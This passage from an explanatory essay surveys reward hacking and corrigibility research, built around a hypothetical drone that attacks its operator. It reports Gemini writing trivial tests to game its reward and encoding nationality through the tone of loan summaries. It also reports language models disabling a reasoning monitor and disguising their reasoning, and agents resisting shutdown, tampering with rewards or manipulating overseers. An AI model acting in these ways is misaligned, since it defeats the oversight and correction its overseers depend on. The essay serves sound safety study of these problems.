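A language model did something very similar in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve small programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and a second model scored them for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote the program, which earned points for passing the tests. After about 500 training steps, Gemini had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Given the problem of sorting a list of numbers, it wrote ten copies of a correct test in which the list was already in order, then a program that passed them all by returning the list unchanged.

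The researchers made this somewhat easier to find by telling the model that it was a bad programmer. They did this because the model was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve. Nobody told it to cheat, but it learned to set itself an easy test because the reward for the second step depended on what it did in the first.

Neither case did any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards, but they argue that this will not last. Their argument applies to any fixed objective that scores outcomes, which includes every rule in the table. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent capable enough to maximise such an objective will produce a catastrophe unless the designer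 supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because an incompetent agent cannot do much damage.

The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks the best possible policy for its score. No drone comes close to that. The paper also finds that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields useful results. The theorem is therefore a warning about using these rules with more capable agents. A false report about a shed is a nuisance if the drone can only take photographs, but it would be a bigger problem if the drone could build the shed.

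### Points for verified strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine has rewarded human drone crews under a rule like this for about two years. Under its Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or incapacitates and each vehicle or weapon it destroys, and spends them on more drones and other equipment in a government online market. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that devised the scheme, said in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." By April 2026, about 95% of the country's drone units were using the scheme, according to a figure from the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

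Officials change the values to change what crews attack. The Independent reported that in 2025 they raised the reward for an infantryman from 6 points to 12. An enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman, according to The Washington Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a pilot at 25 points and a tank at 8, so a crew would have earned about as much for three tanks as for one pilot. The full list is classified.

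The effect of the points on the crews' choice of targets is harder to measure. Ukrainian officials credited units in the scheme with killing or wounding 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. But the number of participating units had also risen, from 95 in August to 400 by early November, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Russia was also sending large numbers of infantry forward in small groups and pulling its vehicles out of reach. Hrytseniuk said that battlefield conditions had determined the new point values. If so, officials adjusted the points to suit the available targets at least as much as crews chose their targets to earn points.

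The system for checking claims resembles the last rule in the table. Crews must submit at least two videos after the strike to support each claim. This makes it hard to invent a kill, although two crews could still film the same burning truck and both claim it. Videos are much weaker evidence of whether a strike was right. The Washington Post described one entry in which a soldier threw his hands above his head and began to run just before the drone reached him. A second video showed his body. Together the videos can establish that the crew hit him, but not whether a commander with more information would have wanted the strike.

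Ukraine's Ministry of Defence confirmed in *Updated e-Points system* that it now awards points for finding targets on reconnaissance missions as well as for hitting them with drones, and announced further rewards for snipers and air-defence crews. It also introduced a multiplier for innovative uses of uncrewed systems. The multiplier may be a sensible way to spread good ideas among soldiers, but it would reward a drone that learns by trial and error for doing something its trainers hadn't thought of.

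A crew misses out on 12 points when its commander forbids a strike on an infantryman, so if only points mattered, it would have the same incentive as Hamilton's drone to kill whoever vetoes a strike. Nobody seems to think Ukraine needs a penalty for shooting commanders, because soldiers care much more about their comrades, the law and the outcome of the war than about points. The scheme is good evidence that officials treat point values as a way to steer a force, but it isn't evidence of what an agent would do if it had learned only from points.

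### Making approval the reward

Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that score outcomes with objectives that score the agent's actions directly. In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design of the second type, the *approval-directed agent*, which has no goal of its own and takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it. Approval is this agent's reward, whereas in the approval-required design it only unlocks the weapon. An operator who considers the action "fire on the operator" will give it the lowest possible rating, and extra hits cannot offset that because they bring no reward.

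The design fails if the agent adds up its ratings over time. Suppose the operator rates each of the drone's ten actions out of 10 and gives an average of 7, for a total of 70. The drone could instead use its first action to replace the operator with a program that awards 10 for everything. The operator would give that action 0 and the program would give the other nine 10 each, for a total of 90 instead of 70.

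That would be *reward tampering*, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish from gaming in their 2021 paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The CoastRunners agent exploited a badly chosen rule without changing it, while a tampering agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. It can change whatever computes the reward, as when the drone replaces the operator, or corrupt the information the computation uses, as when the drone sends a misleading picture of a shed.

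Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for such incentives. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

When the drone earns points per hit, such a path runs from its decision to attack, through the operator's survival and refusals, to the hits and the score. When it earns points per report and the operator can't recall it, no arrow leads from the operator's survival to the score, so the incentive can't exist. If the operator has to confirm the reports, the operator's survival is back on a path to the score, but the drone would lose 100 points by killing them. The diagram alone can't settle that case, because a path is necessary for an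 incentive but not sufficient. It still helps the designer find risks, and the risk on this path is that the drone will deceive the operator.

Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they leave out the ways an agent could tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the reward is a physical object. In the usual version, the agent's reward is the distance between two blocks on the ground. A program standing in for the supervisor moves one block to the right place, but the agent can push the blocks too. Pushing one corrupts the reward for a moment, and pushing the other corrupts it permanently. The paper also counts interfering with an off switch as tampering. Kumar and colleagues offered REALab mainly as a test that designers could run before trusting an agent with a reward it might be able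 to reach.

### One step at a time

The drone that replaced its operator took a zero now to get 90 points later. Under MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent gains nothing from that trade.

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest *r* + *V*, where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect afterwards. Training estimates *V* from what happened in earlier attempts. MONA replaces *V* with *A*, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and favours the action with the largest *r* + *A*. The trainers let the agent act as usual and record what it does. They then split the record into single steps, add *A* to the reward for each step, and train on each step as if nothing came after it.

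Destroying the communication tower before the drone has fired at anything earns no immediate reward. Under ordinary training, *V* is 100 after the tower falls and 70 if it stands, so training favours the attack. MONA leaves the extra 30 points out of the calculation. To discourage the attack, the operator only has to see no good reason for it, and needn't have worked out that the drone would profit from it. This is MONA's main advantage over penalties, which work only against tricks somebody has thought of.

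The agent can still plan ahead, but it learns only plans that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so MONA does not prevent single-step tricks such as a misleading picture that immediately wins a high rating.

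### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the programming task, the ordinary agent scored higher when each agent was graded on its own tests, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent's programs did better on those hidden tests, and its program for the sorting problem did sort the list. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

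In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With one point for a correct decision and minus one for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor checking the summaries for nationality found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to describe the same finances in gloomier language for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

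*Camera Dropbox*, the third task, is the closest of the three to Hamilton's drone. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn two points. The camera corresponds to the drone's operator. In the version that trained a neural network, the ordinary agent ended up blocking the camera to push in both boxes 91.5% of the time and doing the job as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never exploited the camera this way and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from the experiment's public data.

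Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because a short-sighted agent never discovers that it can block the camera. They started with an agent that always blocked it, and MONA training removed the habit. This suggests that the method changes which actions are rewarded as well as which ones the agent happens to try.

In one version of the loan task, the cheating returned when the researchers based the approval on a measured result instead of the overseer's forecast. They gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would make the profitable decision.

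This result counts against the last rule in the table, in which an analyst checks reports afterwards. A later check catches lies that would have fooled the operator, but it also rewards the agent for anything that improves the later result, including steps that nobody understood at the time. Under MONA, by contrast, the overseer has to judge each action before the results are in, and will sometimes approve a mistake.

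### The price of a short horizon

An agent that learns only what its overseer can foresee will miss good ideas that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty producing that move, if it could have produced it at all. In theory, a perfect forecast leads to a perfect policy, and a forecast based on an expert's play leads to a policy at least as good as the expert's. Between those limits, the agent's performance depends on how well the overseer can judge a plan.

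Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. The right horizon depends on how many steps the worst trick takes, which designers generally won't know.

Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for present systems, where they expect developers to detect and patch reward hacking. MONA also gives no guarantee, since training may leave an agent with habits that its rewards never encouraged. An armed drone is a harder case than they had in mind, because it could do unacceptable damage in one step. Safety then depends on the overseer rating that step badly in training and on the policy behaving the same way in the field.

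The forecasts in the Camera Dropbox experiments came from a perfect solution to the task, sometimes with random errors added. Real overseers don't have a perfect solution. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect forecasts with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In his best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time.

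That is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. It isn't strong evidence against MONA either. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most of his configurations only once. He thought the agents probably hadn't trained for long enough. With more training, they might learn to do the job, or learn which classifier mistakes would let them block the camera.

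## Making the agent indifferent to being stopped

Trainers can also keep the 10 points per hit and give the drone a fixed number of points each time it obeys a refusal. In the ten-target example, the operator's three refusals deprive the drone of 30 points. At 8 points per obeyed refusal, it scores 70 + 24 = 94 with the operator in place, so it still gains 6 points by removing the operator. At 12 points, it scores 106 and would lose 6 by removing the operator, but a refusal now earns more than a hit, so the drone gains by provoking refusals. The drone scores 100 with or without the operator only if each obeyed refusal earns 10 points.

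| Payment per obeyed refusal | Score with the operator | Score without | Gain from removing the operator | Gain from one extra refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | +30 | −10 |
| 8 | 94 | 100 | +6 | −2 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 106 | 100 | −6 | +2 |

In general, with *k* refusals, *r* points per hit and *c* points per refusal, the drone gains *k*(*r* − *c*) by removing the operator. Setting *c* equal to *r* makes this gain zero however many refusals there are, whereas the penalty for killing the operator has to grow with their number. This also protects the tower and the antenna, because the drone loses nothing from a refusal and so has no reason to block it.

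If an agent earns more for being stopped than for continuing, it has a reason to get itself stopped. A drone that earns 12 points per refusal could raise its score from 106 to 120 by getting the operator to refuse all ten targets, perhaps by reporting civilians who aren't there. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warned in *Corrigibility* that an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down.

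*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents that aim to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own off-button if it could reach it, and if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. The paper accepts that the agent would have incentives to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. It looks more serious for an armed drone whose operator holds the only button, because the drone could quickly get itself recalled by firing at the wrong target.

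A flat reward of 10 points for each refusal works here only because the drone never misses. Suppose it hits one target nine times in ten and another only half the time, so the targets are worth 9 and 5 points on average. With a flat reward of 7 points for each refusal, the drone gains an average of 2 points by preventing a refusal of the easy target and 2 points by provoking a refusal of the hard one. The reward for a refusal has to match what the drone could have expected from that target at that moment.

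### A payment that adjusts itself

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a scenario much like Hamilton's, in which someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed instead to make the AI indifferent to being stopped.

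Five years later he worked on the idea with Soares and colleagues, whose paper introduced the word *corrigible* for agents that tolerate or assist correction from outside. They studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and set five requirements for the agent's score:

- It must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It must give the agent no reason to prevent the press.
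- It must give the agent no reason to cause the press.
- It must give the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. *N* is the agent's score for its normal task and *S* is a separate score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *N*. If somebody does, it receives *S* plus a compensating term:

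*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

E is the expected value, given the condition after the bar. The first term gives the agent the full reward it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second term subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down, so that it does not gain from being shut down.

Suppose the button recalls the drone. Without a recall, the rest of the mission is worth 50 points on average. After a recall, landing is worth 4 points and flying on is worth 0. The compensating term, added whenever there is a recall, is 50 − 4 = 46. A recalled drone therefore gets 4 + 46 = 50 points if it lands and 0 + 46 = 46 if it flies on, so it lands. Before any recall, it expects 50 points whether or not the operator presses the button.

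Soares and colleagues proved that, in general within their model, the agent obeys the button and will not give up even a fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, the agent pursues its normal task exactly as if it believed nobody ever would.

### What an indifferent drone neglects

An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to preserve the equipment used to stop it. Suppose the drone carries a parachute that it needs only for landing after a recall. Dropping the parachute saves weight and raises the value of the mission from 50 to 51. If a recall then comes, the drone will crash into a town, and the designers have set *S* for that outcome at −1,000. The compensating term becomes 51 + 1,000 = 1,051, which brings the drone's total after a recall to 51. The drone therefore drops the parachute to gain one point, and would do so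 however low the designers set *S*.

The minus sign in the formula causes this, because the drone gets more compensation the worse it becomes at shutting down. *Utility indifference*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Armstrong's paper, gives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The drone has no reason to maintain its radio either, since it expects the same score whether or not a recall gets through. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to tell its programmers about the fault. An indifferent drone would not send a warning if doing so lowered its score even slightly. It would also destroy the operator's truck if the truck blocked the shortest route to a target, because the compensating rewards remove its incentive to silence the operator but give it no incentive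 to spare them.

The same neglect extends to anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Making the machinery stop on command would take a little extra effort, which the agent would not make. This violates the requirement about helpers and successors. They trace the failure to the balancing itself, because an agent that behaves exactly as if nobody will press the button will put no effort into preparing for the press.

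A stranger failure arises because the formula uses the agent's expected score given no press. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the compensating term gives the agent the same 10 points. The agent now expects 10 points instead of 5, although the odds of heads are the same.

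Soares and colleagues called this managing the news. An agent that could not reach its own button could get the same result by committing to behave destructively whenever it got bad news, so that people would shut it down. A drone that found an empty valley might then do something alarming, get recalled and collect the points for a full valley. An agent would also have a reason to disable anything that triggered a shutdown after good news, and to stop its programmers from pressing the button when it did suspiciously well.

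Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) addresses several of these failures. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the agent as adding two expected scores, one with the order fixed as "continue" and one with it fixed as "stop". The agent can't change either order. Fixing the order at "continue" leaves the coin at even odds, so the arm is useless. The drone keeps its parachute because the "stop" score also counts. Keeping it scores 50 + 4 = 54, while dropping it scores 51 − 1,000 = −949.

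Designers then have to decide how much readiness is worth. If they set the crash at −1,000,000 points, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a faulty parachute counts for 1,000 points, twenty times what the rest of the mission is worth, and the drone may do little except check its parachute. Soares and colleagues had foreseen agents that would waste resources repeatedly verifying that they could shut down. They also pointed out that shutdown is hard to define. Construction machinery that halts at once may endanger people nearby, and a drone that obeys by cutting its engines over a town could hurt people below.

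### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The compensating term suits an agent that uses a model of the world to calculate its expected score. An agent that learns by trial and error also learns from the operator's interventions, and may learn to avoid them without such a calculation. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong examined which learning methods have this problem.

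Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. A robot that learns from this will stay indoors, even though its owners want it to fetch boxes and shut it down only to keep it dry.

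*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard learning methods that treat the interruption differently. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they shift its estimate towards a target made up of the immediate reward *r* and the value of the next situation *s*′, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

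- Q-learning target: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among the available actions
- Sarsa target: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose that outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the value 1 to estimate the worth of going outside, because it looks up the best available action even when a human has forced a different one. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when a human shuts the robot down, so its estimate settles near 0.5. Since sorting indoors is worth 0.6, the Sarsa robot stays in, while the Q-learning robot goes out.

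The drone example works the same way if a refusal forces the drone to hold its fire. Q-learning gives the mission an estimated value of 100 points with or without the operator. Sarsa gives it 70 with the operator and 100 without, so only the Sarsa drone's learned estimates favour attacking the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, even when it is interrupted repeatedly. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so. When a human interrupts, the modified version calculates its target from an action that its own policy would have chosen, rather than from the forced action.

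The proof requires a limited environment in which the agent can reach every situation and keeps trying every action. Interruptions must also sometimes fail, though less and less often, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that even an idealised agent, which can learn any environment that follows fixed computable rules, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense. This result counts against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, although nobody could build the idealised agent.

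They left open whether the same is true of *policy-search* methods, which adjust the policy directly towards whatever earned more reward. These include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models. The difficulty is that, in the warehouse example, a method that compares the total reward from trips outside, including rainy days (0.5), with the total from sorting (0.6) will favour staying in.

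Even for Q-learning, the result depends on how the training program records an overridden action. Suppose the drone chooses "fire" and the operator changes this to "hold". If the program records "hold", the estimate for firing stays at 10. But if it records "fire" and a reward of zero, the estimate for firing falls to 7 after many missions, and the drone can raise it again by getting rid of the operator. The same happens if the operator enforces refusals by shooting down the missile, because the drone did fire. Programmers could therefore lose the protection through a record-keeping choice that looks unrelated to safety.

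Safe interruptibility also means that the agent learns nothing from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward and that interruptions only kept the agent out of trouble. These assumptions suit a robot in the rain but fit the drone badly, because an operator who refuses a site next to a hospital is correcting the reward. A Q-learning drone would still value that site at 10 points and would fire on it the next time the operator was slow to object.

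### A free refusal and a small bonus

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) rewrites an agent's existing goal so that the agent accepts correction. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of *update*, a change to the agent's goal that people send through a designated channel. The method has four steps, which the ten-target example can illustrate if each refusal counts as an update. As before, attacking the operator takes up time in which the drone could have earned 10 points, but now the attack always succeeds.

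The designers begin by letting the agent ignore any order without penalty, which removes its reason to resist in any other way. A drone that can simply ignore refusals scores 100 if it does so and only 90 if it spends time attacking the operator first. The designers don't have to list every way of blocking the signal, such as destroying the radio tower, disabling the antenna or flying behind a hill, because each would score lower than ignoring the radio.

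The next step is to make the goal cover a single action. The agent receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, and the reward is a forecast of how many points that action would eventually earn under the original goal. Because the agent already has its reward, it loses nothing if an order later changes its goal. MONA also trains on one step at a time, but it uses the overseer's forecasts, whereas Hudson's method uses the agent's own.

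A short horizon would not be enough unless the drone could also refuse without penalty. If it had to obey, the forecast would be 70 points for carrying on and 90 for attacking the operator, so the one-step reward would still favour the attack.

The designers then calculate the forecast as if the agent were going to ignore all orders, even when it chooses to accept them. Carrying on is now worth 100 points whether the drone ignores refusals or accepts them. Finally, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting. If *a*₀ is an action taken while ignoring orders and *a*₁ is the same action taken while accepting them, the rewards are:

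*R*(*a*₀) = *Q*(*a*₀) and *R*(*a*₁) = *Q*(*a*₀) + δ

| What the drone does | Original goal with free refusal | Transformed goal, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on and ignores refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Carries on and accepts refusals | 70 | 101 |
| Attacks the operator, then ignores refusals | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks the operator, then accepts refusals | 90 | 91 |

The drone earns the bonus for being willing to accept an order, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking refusals, unlike the drone that earned 12 points for each. The coin trick fails too, because the reward is calculated as if the agent ignored its own shutdown button and had to accept the result when the coin landed tails.

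Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning the agent would choose the same actions if it knew that its goal would survive every update. Until the first request for an update, the agent also does as well on the original goal as an agent pursuing it directly. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, so it doesn't cover an agent that wants to keep its current goal for its own sake. The performance result also assumes that the same action leads to the same outcome whatever the agent's goal. That can fail if people treat an agent differently because of its goals, though Hudson expects people to be more cooperative with a corrigible one.

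The transformed goal still does not discourage the agent from blocking orders when it loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the channel at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. The agent may also block orders as a side effect. For example, a drone that would fly faster without its radio would still drop the radio, because the forecast assumes that the drone ignores it anyway. To prevent the agent from building successors that resist correction, Hudson adds a penalty larger than any possible gain from doing so, but designers must already know which actions would create such successors.

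Letting the agent refuse without penalty is also awkward in a weapon, because the drone needs a working way to ignore its operator, and an interlock exists to prevent that.

### How the transformation did in tests

Hudson tested the method on small grids, where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile shut the agent down nine times in ten unless it had first pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was the designated channel for shutdown, so the agent was supposed to disable only the other one. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum of 90%. Agents with the ordinary goal accepted it in 6%. When neither tile was active, the transformed agents always reached the goal.

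Another group of agents could not refuse a designated shutdown, which is how most people would design an off switch. With both tiles active, these agents disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, much as the drone in Hamilton's story attacked the tower.

The results for rewarding shutdown are less informative. One group of agents received 128 points for accepting a designated shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, so a fully trained agent should have sought shutdown, but these agents accepted it in only 9% of runs. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and the later training was probably too short to overcome that habit.

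In a second experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted about 98% of the updates and ordinary agents about 5%. Forcing agents to accept updates taught them to leave supervised fruit alone but keep picking unripe fruit that nobody supervised. On average, these agents picked 0.33 supervised fruit per test, too few to trigger an update in most tests.

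Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. He gave the models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected the plan. When given a way to disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt based on the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. As the method intends, the models still pursued the original goal, cheating about 92% of the time, but accepted the consequences and almost always got caught.

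This is weak evidence for the transformation itself. Hudson instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions would leave the monitor alone after reading that, and Hudson did not compare this prompt with a plain instruction not to disable the monitor. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to produce more robust behaviour than prompting, but the language-model experiment did not test that.

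### No ranking between short and long missions

In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different way to remove the incentive. According to Hudson's summary, Thornley's agent compares possible futures only when they are equally long. It can prefer a good short mission to a bad short mission, but it has no preference between a short mission and a long one.

Suppose the drone will score 30 points if the operator recalls it after one hour and 70 if it flies for two, and that blocking the recall lowers its score by 5. An ordinary drone would block the recall, since 65 is more than 30. Thornley's drone would compare one-hour missions only with each other, and two-hour missions only with each other. Blocking lowers its score in both comparisons, so it would not block the recall.

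Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the drone were indifferent between the two missions, one extra point for the longer mission would make it prefer that one, whereas an agent with no preference between them would still have none. Thornley's approach therefore avoids the main weakness of giving points for refusals, which made the drone indifferent only at exactly 10 points.

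Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and does not guarantee corrigibility, because it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose a recall after one hour fails once in a million times. The drone can choose between a plan that scores 30 points if the mission lasts one hour and 60 if it lasts two, and a plan that scores 20 and 80. If it gives each length equal weight, the second plan wins by an average of 50 to 45. But the recall will almost always end the mission after one hour, so the drone has given up 10 points to prepare for a second hour that it should not expect. Giving the longer mission less weight would fix this example, but the weights cannot simply follow the real probabilities, or the drone would again have a reason to change those probabilities.

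### Obeying a stop order that never comes

All of these methods try to make an agent obey a stop order or not interfere with it. Carey and Everitt show that this isn't enough. Their running example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. It might disobey the user by opening a new window after being told to stop. It might also steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop.

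They set three conditions for an agent under proper control:

- *Obedience*: if the human asks the agent to shut down, it certainly does, along with any helpers it has created.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever the information they have makes stopping the agent better, on average, than letting it continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline.

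Vigilance depends partly on the human, so an agent that meets the conditions with one operator can fail them with another. Without the caution condition, an agent could satisfy the other two by obeying every order and keeping its operator fully informed, yet make itself so indispensable that nobody dares to stop it. An extreme case would be a drone carrying a bomb that would explode over a city if anyone switched the drone off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the baseline.

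Indifference does not ensure that the human stays vigilant, because it gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed. In one example, the human is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue, and will ask for the right one unless the agent interferes. Manipulating the human slightly raises the agent's ordinary reward but sometimes prevents a request to stop. An agent with the compensating term manipulates the human and then obeys whatever order it receives. The human's average payoff is −1/4, compared with zero if the agent had shut down. Causal indifference leads to the same result.

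The drone that earns exactly 10 points per refusal has the same flaw. Suppose sending sharp pictures takes time worth one point over the whole mission. The drone scores 99 if it sends sharp pictures and 100 if it sends blurred ones, so it sends blurred ones. It has obeyed every order it received, but the operator can no longer make out the hospital and raises no objection to the strike.

An agent can also do well without obeying, by guessing what people want and acting on it. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of the instruction. The user gets the right outcome only if the chatbot has guessed correctly and the user doesn't mind being overruled. If the user wants the chatbot to do as it is told, the same behaviour leaves them worse off than switching the chatbot off would.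 Obedience protects people whose wishes differ from what the agent or its designers expected, as long as those people remain vigilant.

Hudson's method guarantees only obedience. Hudson suggests that the original goal could cover keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless, but whoever writes that goal would then have to solve both problems.

Carey and Everitt propose a more direct method, in which the agent maximises its ordinary score but may choose only policies that satisfy all three conditions. Designers could try to approximate vigilance by training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or by having other AI systems debate those consequences in front of the operator. But the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, so it fails if the operator misses even one reason to stop the agent. To check vigilance and caution exactly, the agent would also need an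 accurate account of what the human values. With such an account, designers could build an agent that maximised those values directly, and would have much less need for a stop order.

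## Making the agent want the operator's judgement

Nobody has an accurate account of everything people value, so Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose building agents that try to do what their operator wants but treat their own estimate of what that is as uncertain. Unlike an indifferent drone, such an agent has a reason to repair a broken radio, because it can learn what the operator wants from the operator's refusals.

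### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the idea into a game between a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering a single action and moves first. It has three choices:

- *Act*: go ahead without consulting the human, for instance by disabling the switch.
- *Switch off*: do nothing, which is worth 0.
- *Defer*: announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

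The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U* but cannot write down a complete set of preferences for the robot in advance. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. The robot tries to make the human's result as good as possible, so the two players receive the same score.

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. By deferring, the robot therefore gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

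Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

A robot that defers to a rational human keeps the benefit it would give up by switching itself off and avoids the harm it would risk by acting alone. Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains whenever the action could be either good or bad.

This reverses the result for a human who interrupts at random, because here the human interrupts only when the action is bad, and the robot accounts for this.

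### One strike, three choices

Suppose a drone has found a site. It estimates a 70% chance that a strike would be worth 10 points to its commanders and a 30% chance that it would be worth −40, because the building next door may be a hospital. The operator knows whether it is one.

- Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an operator who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

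Over ten such sites, the operator is worth 70 points to the drone, the same as under the approval-required design. This design, however, does not lock the weapon. Without the operator, the drone holds its fire because it expects a blind strike to do more harm than good. A forged approval is useless to it because the forgery contains no information about the hospital.

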